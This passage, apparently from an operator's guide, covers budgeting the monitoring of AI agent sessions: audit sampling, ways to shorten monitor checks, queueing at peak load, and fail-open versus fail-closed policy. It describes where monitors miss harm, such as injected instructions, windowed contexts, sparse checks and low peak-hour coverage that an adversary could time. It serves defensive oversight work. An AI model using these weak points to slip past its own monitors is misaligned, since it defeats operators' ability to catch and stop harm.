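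The operator can't simply count these finds, because the sample now contains far too many near misses. Each find has to stand for all the sessions like it that the operator did not check. Its weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so a find from a group sampled at one in five counts as five and a find from a group sampled at one in fifty counts as fifty. A typical 90 days might look like this:

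| Group | Sessions per day | Chance of selection | Confirmed finds | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 150,000 | 1 in 5 | 23 | 5 | 115 |
| Lowest scores | 800,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The total is 165. Dividing by 90% recall gives 183 harmful sessions in 90 days, or 2.0 a day, which matches the true number. If the operator ignored the weights and applied the sample's overall detection rate to all 950,000 sessions, the estimate would be 6.1 a day, three times the true number.

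The weighted estimate is still rough, with an approximate 95% range of 0.7 to 3.4 harmful sessions a day. Its margin of error depends on the squares of the weights, so the single find with a weight of 50 contributes about four fifths of the uncertainty. In this example, weighted sampling gives the operator 24 finds to learn from, while an even 5.2% sample would give only about eight, with almost the same margin of error.

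The same estimate can be used to calculate the probe's recall on live traffic. In 90 days, the cascade catches about 648 harmful sessions, which implies that the probe escalates 720, given the full check's recall. With 183 missed, the probe's recall is 720 out of 903, or 80%. The range for missed sessions gives a recall between 70% and 92%.

The estimate would be most precise if the checks were spread more evenly, with each group sampled in proportion to the square root of its rate of harm. In the example, that means checking about one in eight near misses and one in 27 low-scoring sessions, which would shrink the margin of error by about 15% and produce a find every five or six days. Putting every check just below the threshold would produce the most finds. But both allocations rely on guesses about where the harm is, and the sample exists partly to test those guesses. Whatever the guesses,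 every group should have a sampling rate above zero, because weighting can't correct for sessions that had no chance of selection.

### Does the chance of an audit change behaviour?

All these calculations assume that auditing doesn't change the number of harmful sessions. But people sometimes behave better when they know someone may check their work, so audits can also prevent harm.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this on 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance of an audit.

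Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also collected local prices and wages, then compared the real cost with what the village had reported. The team built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears through ordinary handling.

In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain of an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and was significant (p = 0.034). One way of adjusting for the groups used in the random draw cut the effect on roads alone to 4.8 points, which could well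 be due to chance, but barely changed the result that included related works. On balance, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that the audits reduced theft.

The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the effect. Engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, an audit that was certain to happen cost about $500 and left a village $245 better off on average after all costs.

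Even so, almost a fifth of the money went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts, which could not prove a crime. Theft fell furthest, to an estimated 6% of spending, where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from an audit's findings.

Officials also adapted to the audits, which covered the accounts and the road but not the list of workers, and more of the jobs went to project officials' relatives. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later paper with the same main title as Olken's, found another side effect in the same experiment. Inviting ordinary villagers to meetings about the project reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but not in villages with one. Olken had found little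 effect from the invitations on average, so this result depends on splitting the villages into smaller groups. It is still a reason for an operator who announces audits to keep encouraging users and staff to report problems.

The results carry over best to people who use an AI service because, like the village officials, they can learn about an audit and lose something, such as their account, if it goes badly. The size of the effect is much harder to transfer. Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, so an operator can't use the experiment to predict what would happen if coverage rose from 1% to 5%.

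The case that random checks deter harm is much weaker for AI models. A village head feared public embarrassment and losing an election. A model can respond to audits only if its instructions or training contain information about them, and whether it then behaves better depends on how its developers trained it. The Indonesian results are not evidence of how a model would respond. Until operators have tested for deterrence in the model they are monitoring, they should assume that random checks find harm but do not deter it.

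An operator could copy Olken's design to measure the effect of announced audits on its own customers. It would tell a randomly chosen half of them that it had increased its audits, then fully check 10,000 random sessions from each half. If 1% of sessions normally broke the rules and the notice cut that by 30%, the same proportion as in Indonesia, the operator would confirm about 100 violations in one half and 70 in the other, or fewer if the checks missed some. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. The test could show whether announced audits reduce more common kinds of misuse, but the example's ten harmful sessions a day are far too rare for it to work on them.

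## Shortening a check without blinding it

Every plan so far has paid one unit for a full check. A shorter check stretches the budget over more sessions, but whether that helps depends on where the operator uses it. Suppose a shortened check costs 0.4 units and its recall drops from 90% to 60%. Spent on random sessions, the example's budget now covers a quarter of them instead of a tenth:

10 harmful sessions × 25% coverage × 60% recall = 1.5 caught per day.

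That beats the 0.9 from full checks, but false alarms rise from 1,000 to 2,500 a day at the same 1% false-positive rate. In the cascade, the same shortened check lowers the daily catch from 7.2 to 4.8. Using the savings to escalate more sessions can't make up the difference, since even escalating a fifth of all sessions would catch only 5.6. An operator should therefore shorten checks on sessions that would otherwise go unchecked, and use the full check on sessions that a screen has already flagged.

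An average recall of 60% also hides which harm the shorter check misses, and that depends on what the operator cut.

### The three parts of a monitor

An operator can spend less on monitoring by showing the monitor less of the session, running it at fewer steps, using a smaller model, having it reason less, or repeating its readings fewer times.

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built to compare such choices has about 6,200 transcripts. In 1,747 of them, a user gives the agent a series of requests, and in about two thirds of these the requests are harmful when taken together. In another 2,828, a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947. The rest are the refusals that monitors often flagged by mistake. The transcripts with injected instructions begin with recorded runs of other models, which Gemma 4, a mid-sized model,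 then continued. In all the other transcripts, Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and invented the tool results. Real traffic may therefore be harder or easier to monitor.

The table gives results for four of the 17 configurations, with Gemma 4 also acting as the monitor. AUC (area under the curve) is the ranking score used earlier, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall is measured with at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged.

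| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split-up requests | Recall | AUC, injected instructions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Whole session so far; the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Quotes picked from the session; the agent's conduct | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | 99.5% |
| Whole session so far; the overall purpose of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | none possible |

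The last monitor fails on injected instructions because it judges the conversation, which contains the attacker's text whether or not the agent obeyed it. It gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so no threshold could keep false alarms under 10%. Asking about the agent's action instead fixed this at no extra cost, so an operator should choose the right question before shortening the check.

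### Reading less of the session

A monitor that reads only the current message reads each message once. In the earlier 50-step example, it reads 100,000 tokens instead of the equivalent of 345,000. As the table shows, recall falls by about 16 points on split-up requests, as expected, but it also falls by 18 points on injected instructions, even though the agent carries those out in a single step. The monitor can't see that the user never asked for a bank transfer, for example, so the transfer looks ordinary.

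One compromise is to show the monitor only the last few steps. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tried this in *StepShield* on 639 sessions in which a coding agent did something unauthorised. They counted a flag as timely if it came at the agent's first wrong step or within the next three.

| What the monitor read | Recall | Share of flags that were timely | Harmful sessions flagged in time | Time per check |
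|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 58% | 52% | 30% | 0.51 s |
| With 3 preceding steps | 60% | 56% | 34% | 0.62 s |
| With 5 preceding steps | 62% | 59% | 37% | 0.71 s |
| With all preceding steps | 60% | 55% | 33% | 0.85 s |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal. The evidence for this is weak, because the four-point gap between reading five preceding steps and reading the full history could be chance in a sample of this size. The sessions also had at most 20 steps, so five preceding steps often covered much of the history. The evidence that reading five preceding steps works better than reading the current step alone is stronger.

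A sliding window may not save money. Providers discount repeated text only when it starts from the same point, and a six-step window starts at a new point each time. In the 50-step session, a monitor using the window would read 570,000 tokens at full price, while reading the whole history with the discount would cost the same as 345,000 full-price tokens. At those prices, the window becomes cheaper only in sessions longer than about 98 steps.

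Fixed blocks keep the discount. If the monitor's context is cleared after every ten steps, the total drops to 145,000 tokens, but the monitor can no longer connect events in different blocks. Suppose a user says at step 4 that a certain table must be kept, and the agent deletes it at step 31. To a monitor that started reading at step 31, the deletion looks like routine clean-up. Repeating the user's instructions at the top of every block would restore this link and add only a few hundred tokens. It would not help with harm that accumulates through the agent's own actions. To catch that, the monitor needs a running record of what looked suspicious earlier.

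According to Pramod and colleagues, however, Arike and colleagues (2026) found that monitors often do better when shown less. Their method has one model pick out relevant quotes and another judge the quotes without seeing the session. Pramod and colleagues' version, the third monitor in the first table, matched the whole-session monitor on Gemma 4. On Qwen3.6 27B, though, its recall on split-up requests was 86%, compared with 95% for the whole-session monitor. The judge can't assess anything the first model fails to quote. The first model also still has to read the whole session, so the operator saves money only by using a cheaper model for that job.

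These results are compatible. Showing the monitor less helps when a few passages contain the evidence and the rest is distraction, provided that the method for choosing those passages is reliable. It makes monitoring worse when the harm comes from a combination of distant steps, because each step may look harmless alone.

Whether a long history hurts a monitor also depends on the model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened sessions from 2 to 64 turns in the set-up where its seven monitors had done best. Two of them lost up to 39 points and ended barely better than chance, while the other five held steady or improved by up to nine. The short-session results did not predict which would fail. An operator should test the chosen model on sessions as long as the longest in its own traffic. If performance holds up, cost is the only reason to cut the history.

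### Looking less often

A blocking check has to flag harm in time to stop it. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the final goal. In the password-theft session described earlier, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window is ten messages for split-up requests but only two for injected instructions, which is just enough for the agent to announce an action and then do it.

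Running a whole-history monitor only at every fifth step cuts the amount of text it reads over the 50-step session by more than half. But if the harm window lasts a single step, a check falls within it only one time in five. The other four times, the monitor correctly flags the act from the history a few steps later, after the money has gone. A ten-message harm window covers two or three steps, so a check would fall within it about half the time.

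Reading less at each check also combines badly with checking less often. A monitor that runs every fifth step and reads only that step never reads the other four fifths of the session, so it can't flag harm in those steps, even late. Each check should cover at least every step since the previous check.

Monitors that run at every step seldom flag late. On split-up requests, at most 3% of harmful transcripts were flagged late by any monitor whose timing Pramod and colleagues broke down this way. The more common error is flagging too early. The monitor that judged actions over the whole session put its first flag inside the window in 43% of harmful split-up transcripts, but in only 21% when its threshold was set beforehand on separate harmless transcripts. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email.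 Stopping there still prevents the harm, but harmless work can contain similar preparation.

A monitor can have high recall even when the timing of its flags is useless. In *StepShield*, a set of 847 fixed text-matching rules flagged 86% of harmful sessions and 78% of harmless ones, but its flags were no better timed than random ones.

A better way to check less often is to choose steps by what the agent is about to do. The monitor can run before a tool call that sends, deletes, pays or changes permissions, and skip calls that only fetch information. This works only if the operator has sorted the tools correctly, so the monitor should also check a random sample of the calls it would otherwise skip. If a call in that sample turns out to be harmful, the operator has sorted a tool incorrectly.

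### Using a smaller model

Pramod and colleagues ran the whole-session action monitor on four sizes of the same model family, Qwen3.5, again allowing at most 10% false positives.

| Parameters | Recall, split-up requests | Recall, injected instructions | Injected instructions flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% | 26% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 88% | 77% |
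| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% | 94% |

The 4-billion-parameter model loses five points on split-up requests but 27 on injected instructions, so an operator who tested only on split-up requests would miss the larger loss. Recognising a suspicious series of requests seems to need less ability than noticing that an ordinary-looking action has nothing to do with what the user wanted.

Training can recover part of the loss. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) labelled the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. They trained small monitors to choose between letting the agent continue, asking the user and stopping the agent, depending on how close that step was. They tested monitors on 4,033 sessions.

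| Monitor | Harmful sessions not stopped in time | Harmless sessions left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion, untrained | 33% | 64% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion | 28% | 80% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion | 22% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 83% |

The 8-billion-parameter monitor stops as much harm as Claude Sonnet 5 but interrupts more than twice as many harmless sessions. For the example service, those extra interruptions would far outweigh the compute saved. Even Claude Sonnet 5 interrupts 11% of harmless sessions, which would be unworkable at a million sessions a day, so none of these monitors could be used to block sessions on its own at these settings.

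Gu and colleagues also used a test that an operator can copy, pairing 327 harmful sessions with harmless ones on the same task. The untrained model judged both sessions correctly in only 36% of pairs and flagged both as harmful in 55%, which suggests it was reacting to the subject. The trained 4-billion-parameter monitor judged both correctly in 75.5% of pairs.

A higher price does not guarantee a better monitor. Of 108 harmful sessions in *StepShield*, Claude Opus 4 flagged 93 in time and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 92, at a fiftieth of the price. Both wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless sessions. These models are old, but the comparison is worth repeating with current ones before paying for the larger model.

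### Allowing less reasoning

Cutting a monitor's written reasoning is often the safest way to shorten a check, because the reasoning added little in the tests described earlier. Felicia and colleagues found that better instructions helped more. When asked only whether each step was safe, their monitor had 52% recall and flagged 44% of harmless sessions. Instructions with a list of violations and examples raised recall to 62% and lowered false flags to 36%. Requiring reasoning as well brought these to 64% and 35%, but nearly tripled the time per check. Without written reasoning, a monitor is most likely to miss harm that takes several inferences to recognise, and a test set of obvious violations would not reveal this.

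A strict limit on output can fail much worse. When Pramod and colleagues served Qwen3.6 with its default settings, the model used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score. The software recorded each missing score as the lowest possible score. With one prompt, AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing.

On a live service, this failure would look like a day with few alerts. The operator can detect it without labelled sessions by counting how many different scores the monitor produces. In this case, the number fell from 303 to 10. A missing score should count as a failed check and trigger another attempt.

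### Stopping when the verdict is clear

Many monitors read a session several times and average the scores. Most sessions don't need every reading, and the operator can use a sequential test to decide when to stop.

Suppose a small model reads a whole session for 0.1 units and votes "harmful" or "harmless", and is right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless sessions. A harmful session is four times as likely as a harmless one to get a "harmful" vote, so each "harmful" vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each "harmless" vote divides it by 4. The operator wants at least 90% recall and a false positive rate of at most 1%. The standard rule is to flag the session when the ratio reaches 90% / 1% = 90, and clear it when the ratio falls to 10% / 99%, or about 0.1.

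Two "harmless" votes in a row bring the ratio to 1/16, so the operator clears the session. Three "harmful" votes in a row bring it to 64, which is not enough to flag the session, but a fourth brings it to 256, which is. In general, the operator clears a session when "harmless" leads by two votes and flags it when "harmful" leads by four.

This rule has 94% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.37%. Harmless sessions need 3.3 readings on average, and 64% of them need only two. An operator who fixed the number in advance would need eleven readings to do as well on both measures. At 0.33 units per session, the example's budget would cover 30% of sessions and catch 2.8 harmful ones a day, with about 1,100 false alarms.

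That calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which is optimistic when one model casts them all. If the model fails to recognize a kind of harm, it will vote "harmless" twice and the test will clear the session with high confidence. Using different models for the votes should help. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Koran and colleagues (2026) in which three different monitors gained 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor. The operator can also run the full check on a small random sample of the sessions cleared after two votes.

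Stopping a check partway through a session is riskier. The monitor can safely flag a session as soon as the agent has clearly done something harmful, because nothing later can undo that verdict. But flagging early saves almost nothing, since only ten sessions in a million are harmful. Nearly all the savings would come from clearing sessions early, which would miss an agent that first does harm after the check stops.

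If an operator allows early clearance, it should happen only at points where tests show that the evidence is already good. Placement made a large difference in a system that Ruan and colleagues built to stop agents that were failing. In one setting, the system had to let at least 90% of successful runs finish. Applying the same error allowance at each of six checkpoints saved 8% of the tokens. Putting the whole allowance at the best single checkpoint saved 40%, and fitting the allowance to when failure became predictable saved 60%.

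### Comparing the short check with the full one

An operator can find out what a shorter check misses by running it and the full check on the same harmful test sessions. Suppose the full check catches 180 of 200 and the short one catches 170. If each had run on a different set of 200 sessions, that difference could easily be chance. When both run on the same set, the operator can count the sessions where they disagree. If the full check alone caught 14 and the short check alone caught 4, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

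Reading the 14 cases is more useful than knowing the percentage. If most of them depend on an instruction from much earlier in the session, the operator can put that instruction back into what the monitor reads. The test set needs harm at the beginning, middle and end of sessions, and some cases where the pieces of evidence are many steps apart. Otherwise a check that reads only the last few steps may get a perfect score.

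### When people hurry

A person often does the last part of a check, and cutting that review from ten minutes to five doubles the number of flags a team can handle. Studies of inspectors in other fields suggest that the mistakes caused by shorter reviews are more often missed problems than false alarms.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed US patent examiners through promotions that reduced the time allowed for each application. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. An examiner has to find grounds to reject an application and write them down. Similarly, a reviewer of AI sessions usually has to do more work to confirm a flag than to dismiss it.

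The order and timing of checks matter too. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found that food-safety inspectors recorded fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, and fewer when an inspection threatened to run past their usual finishing time. Inspectors recorded more after visiting a business with poor compliance. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for every real case may become less likely to report problems.

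Neither study measured people reviewing AI sessions, so an operator should test for the same effects. Shuffling the flags before assigning them keeps the hardest cases from collecting at the end of a shift. The operator can then add known harmful sessions to the queue at random times and check whether reviewers miss more of them late in the day or after the time per flag is cut.

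## Keeping checks running at peak load

The example service handles 75,000 sessions an hour during its eight peak hours and 25,000 an hour during the other sixteen, so monitoring hardware with enough capacity for the day's total can still fall far short during the peak.

### Why monitoring loses out first

An operator who runs monitors on the same chips as paying traffic has to divide those chips between the two at peak load. Suppose the operator in the example has hardware for 79,167 units an hour. That is enough for generation at the usual peak plus 4,167 full checks, the hourly average of the monitoring budget. If traffic rises 5% above the usual peak, generation takes 78,750 units and leaves 417 for monitoring. Coverage drops from 5.6% to 0.5% without customers noticing.

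Customers notice late answers and may leave because of them, but nobody is waiting for an after-the-fact check, so it is the easiest work to postpone. Demand for checks also rises with traffic, because the sessions that fill the generation queue soon fill the monitoring queue too.

Overload also slows monitors more than most other work. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.12 billion requests to a hosting platform. On a popular model, the longest waits for a first token rose sharply once a server's load passed a certain level, especially when the input was long, but the time spent writing the answer hardly changed. Monitors are exposed to this delay because they usually have long inputs and short outputs.

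A rented monitor may even become less accurate under heavy load. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) lists ways providers may save compute at such times, such as pruning prompts or sending requests to a quantized model, which stores its numbers less precisely. These are possibilities, not documented practice at a particular company. An operator can test for them by comparing the monitor's recall at busy and quiet times.

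### How waits grow as hardware fills up

Utilisation is the share of capacity in use. When work arrives faster than the hardware can process it, the queue grows as long as the overload lasts. Queues still form below 100% utilisation because arrivals are uneven.

The simplest standard model has one server, random arrivals and check times that vary at random. If *u* is the utilisation, then:

average wait = average check time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

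With a 33-second check, the average wait is 33 seconds at 50% utilisation, about two minutes at 80%, five minutes at 90% and 54 minutes at 99%.

Many servers sharing one queue do much better, because one long check doesn't hold up all the others. Suppose the example's hardware can run 38 checks at once, or about 4,145 an hour. A cascade that escalates 5% of sessions sends it 3,750 checks an hour at peak, and the average wait is about four seconds. If the share escalated rises to 5.4%, the hardware receives 4,050 checks an hour, 8% more, and the average wait rises to about half a minute.

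Little's law connects the length of a queue to the wait:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

By Little's law, if 3,750 checks arrive each hour and 500 are waiting on average, the average wait is eight minutes. The law holds for bursty traffic too, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing.

The formula for waits is less robust, because it assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) makes the same assumption and states that its predictions are too optimistic for bursty traffic, and more so as load nears full capacity. Engineers measure burstiness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap. It equals 1 when arrivals fit the formula's assumption. By a common approximation, a coefficient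 of 2 makes the average wait in the single-server model about two and a half times as long.

### How uneven the traffic is

Traffic varies by the hour and by the second, and the two patterns cause different problems. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekday-night requests on an agent platform with over 10,000 graphics processors fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. The threefold difference in the example is smaller than that. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that requests to a Chinese routing service were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m.

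Not every service has such a cycle. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily pattern in 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace with customers around the world. But even in the steadiest group of models, the busiest 5% of seconds carried nearly 9.5% of an hour's requests, almost twice what they would carry if requests were spread evenly. For other models, the figure reached 15 to 18% in some hours.

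A burst lasting a few seconds can delay a blocking check but hardly matters to one that can wait until evening. Burstiness also depends on the source of the traffic. *ServeGen* (2025) found no bursts during a day of role-playing traffic, where people typed messages, but two days of continuous bursts on a general-purpose model. It says the bursts probably came from programs submitting requests in batches. Most models in Nixon and colleagues' data had bursty traffic, including heavily used ones. Busy periods tended to follow busy periods, so a queue may get no chance to recover between bursts.

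Operators can forecast much of their peak load. *WarmServe* (2025) predicts the peak in each five-minute window from previous days and the most recent windows, with an average accuracy of 92.7%. Operators can use such forecasts to reserve monitoring capacity before a peak, with a margin for forecast error.

### One day at the example service

Suppose the operator has separate monitoring hardware sized for the daily average of 4,167 full checks an hour. If it checks as many random sessions as it can and leaves the rest unchecked, coverage is still 10% over the day, but it is 4,167 / 75,000 = 5.6% in peak hours and 4,167 / 25,000 = 16.7% outside them.

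The operator could instead select 10% of sessions all day and queue any checks that the hardware can't run immediately. At peak, 7,500 checks arrive each hour and the hardware finishes 4,167, so the backlog grows by 3,333 an hour. After eight hours it reaches 26,667, and a newly selected session waits 6.4 hours for its check. Outside the peak, 2,500 checks arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by 1,667 an hour. It clears after 16 hours, when the next peak begins.

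| | Drop the excess | Queue the excess | Queue, with 20% spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity per hour | 4,167 | 4,167 | 5,000 |
| Coverage in peak hours | 5.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Coverage in other hours | 16.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest backlog | 0 | 26,667 | 20,000 |
| Average wait | 0 | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Longest wait | 0 | 6.4 hours | 4 hours |
| Time to clear after the peak | 0 | 16 hours | 8 hours |

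If harm is spread evenly over all sessions, dropping checks and queueing them both catch 0.9 harmful sessions a day, because both run 100,000 checks. But when the operator drops checks, six of the ten harmful sessions fall in hours when only 5.6% of sessions are checked, and an adversary who knows those hours can get more harmful sessions through unchecked by running them then.

Spare capacity matters most after an unusually busy day. If traffic is 5% higher than normal for a day, hardware sized for the average load still has 5,000 checks left when the next peak begins. That backlog carries over through each day of normal traffic until a quieter day lets the hardware catch up. With 20% spare capacity, the busier day's backlog clears in under ten hours. Avoiding any backlog would require capacity for 7,500 checks an hour. That is 80% more hardware than the daily average requires, and it would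 be idle 44% of the time.

Using generation hardware at night could be cheaper. If the operator owns enough chips for peak generation and leaves them idle afterwards, they could clear the whole backlog in about half an hour, and the longest wait would fall to about 3.6 hours. Real services may have less idle hardware. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, the large night-time drop in requests lowered processor utilisation only from 74.8% to 61.4%, so an operator should measure how much hardware is free.

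### Six ways to handle a shortfall

The right response depends mainly on whether someone can undo the harm. An operator can restore a changed setting but can't recall a stolen customer list.

Some harms become irreversible while the check is in the queue. If a bank can cancel a payment only within two hours, a check after one hour can still save the money, but a check after 6.4 hours can't. For each kind of harm, the operator should set a maximum delay that leaves enough time to act on the result.

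| Response | What it takes at the example's peak | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop checks | 3,333 fewer checks an hour | Minor harm that recurs |
| Shorten checks | About three quarters of checks cut to 0.4 units | Reversible harm that a partial reading can reveal |
| Postpone checks | Waits of up to 6.4 hours | Harm that stays reversible for at least a day |
| Reserve capacity | 80% more monitoring hardware | Irreversible actions |
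| Borrow from generation | 4.4% of generation's hardware | Irreversible actions during a temporary peak |
| Slow generation | 44% of new sessions held back | Irreversible actions that can wait |

An operator who drops checks should drop them at random. A simple time limit would mostly drop checks on the longest sessions, because those take longest to read, and they are often the ones in which an agent has done the most.

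Shortening some checks lets the operator cover more sessions than dropping the excess. With the hypothetical short check, which takes 0.4 units and has 60% recall, the operator could maintain 10% coverage during the peak. The hardware would run 1,944 full checks and 5,556 short ones an hour, and catch about 0.4 of the six peak-time harmful sessions a day, compared with 0.3 if the operator dropped the excess. The operator can also queue the sessions that got a short check for a full check at night, to catch some of the harmful ones the short check missed.

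Postponing a check preserves its recall but can increase the compute it needs. Nixon and colleagues found that 99% of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 15 minutes, so providers have little reason to keep stored results for hours. If Anthropic ran its self-assessment screen six hours late, Claude would probably have to reread the whole conversation. Waiting adds much less compute for a monitor that reads each session only once.

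None of these three responses protects against irreversible actions, which need blocking checks. In Zheng and colleagues' data, successive model calls in an automated tool loop started a median of 8.3 seconds apart. At that pace, an agent could pass through a harm window of two messages in under 20 seconds.

Reserving hardware for blocking checks is most dependable, but borrowing it from generation can be cheaper when the need is brief. In the three-stream version of the example, suppose 60% of each stream's sessions occur in peak hours. Checking every production agent takes 5,625 units an hour at peak, which is 1,458 more than the monitoring hardware provides. Borrowing the difference would take less than 2% of the hardware that generates sessions. Customers would wait slightly longer if that hardware had spare capacity, and much longer if it was close to full.

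The operator could instead delay some production agents. The monitoring hardware can check 278 of their sessions an hour, but 375 arrive, so 97 an hour would have to wait to start. By the end of the peak, 778 sessions would be waiting, and the last would wait 2.8 hours. Delaying agents would affect about one in 800 of the service's peak sessions, whereas slowing all traffic until checks caught up would affect almost half.

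Many scheduled tasks recur too often to delay until night, even though no user is watching them run. Automated triggers started 35.8% of the tasks Zheng and colleagues examined. Of the recurring tasks, 88.3% were in groups that typically repeated at least every 30 minutes. Delaying such a task for 2.8 hours would mean skipping at least five runs, so the operator should ask customers which scheduled tasks can wait.

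### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets unchecked work through when the monitor can't keep up, and fails closed if it holds that work back. The choice matters whenever a check is supposed to block something, even if there is enough hardware, because hardware can break down.

Suppose monitoring stops for one peak hour in the three-stream example. Failing closed on chat would hold 67,500 sessions to delay an expected 0.45 points of harm, while failing closed on production agents would hold 375 sessions to delay an expected 7.5 points. Holding a production session delays, on average, 3,000 times as much harm as holding a chat. The operator should let chats continue and hold the production agents until the monitor works again.

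Holding individual actions disrupts less than holding whole sessions. An agent waiting for permission to delete a table can still read files and draft a report. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change can cause damage, so the operator should require the verdict before the first irreversible step. Holding work also adds traffic if customers' software keeps resubmitting requests that have timed out, so the software should wait longer after each failed attempt.

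Microsoft chose to fail open for its Azure OpenAI service, which runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has the usual success code and stop reason. The only sign that filtering didn't finish is an error message in a separate field for filter results, which Microsoft advises customers to check.

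Returning answers unchecked when the filter fails is a reasonable default if a person will read the text, because it keeps the service running. It is much riskier when a program acts on the answer. A customer can make its own application fail closed by withholding any answer that arrives with the filter error. This works best when the application receives the whole answer at once, because a user who watches an answer appear word by word may read it before the application can withhold it.

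In November 2023, Microsoft offered an asynchronous mode that showed text without waiting for the filter, so users could see some harmful passages before the filter reacted. Customers had to apply for access, and Microsoft approved only trusted customers with particular uses.

Under OpenAI's rule for its own training runs and evaluations, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the required pause as immediate once that time is up.

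The rule requires a justification for continuing, so a shortage of reviewers leads to a pause instead of an ignored alert. But OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring finds something, so an activity could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. Any wait for a session's first check adds to that. The rule suits a long training run that is gradually going wrong, but it can't stop a theft that takes 20 seconds. For that, OpenAI relies on other safeguards, such as isolating risky work from the internet.

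Under this rule, alerts also queue for human responders. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, one responder can clear three that arrive together, but a fourth will force a pause. Alerts about security boundaries may take much longer. An operator who adopts the rule should plan for several alerts at once, since one faulty tool or one attacker can trigger alerts in many sessions.

Pausing a whole class of work is expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume. The company says its tighter security has brought great cost and delays to its research. An operator with paying customers would face even more pressure to make exceptions, so it should decide before the first outage who can grant them.

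### A load policy

The cascade makes the peak easier to manage because hardware sized for average load can still run the most valuable checks, those on escalated sessions. With the probe running, the operator can run 4,125 full checks an hour. Escalated sessions need 3,750 of those at peak, which leaves 375 for the random audit sample, compared with 2,875 in other hours. Most audit checks therefore have to wait until night. An audit sample of 49,000 sessions a day would use all the remaining capacity, but with a sample of 40,000 the backlog would clear about 11 hours after the peak.

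An operator could adopt this policy, changing the limits to suit its own service:

1. Reserve hardware for blocking checks on irreversible actions. Provide enough for the busiest five minutes in the forecast at no more than 80% utilisation. Let other checks use it when it is idle, but make them give way immediately.

2. Run escalated sessions next, in order of the harm a check is expected to prevent. Run the random audit sample last.

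3. If blocking checks wait more than ten seconds on average, automatically move up to 5% of generation's hardware to monitoring.

4. Never carry out an irreversible action without a verdict. If any blocking check has waited a minute, stop starting new sessions for agents that can take such actions. Let existing sessions continue with reversible work.

5. If an escalated session has waited an hour for its full check, give it a short check. Keep its place in the queue for the full one.

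6. Select the audit sample by chance at the same rate all day, and save the logs. Finish checking each day's sample before the next peak. If that is impossible, drop checks by chance and record how many came from each hour.

7. Let ordinary chats continue if their screen fails. Label them as unscreened and screen the saved logs later.

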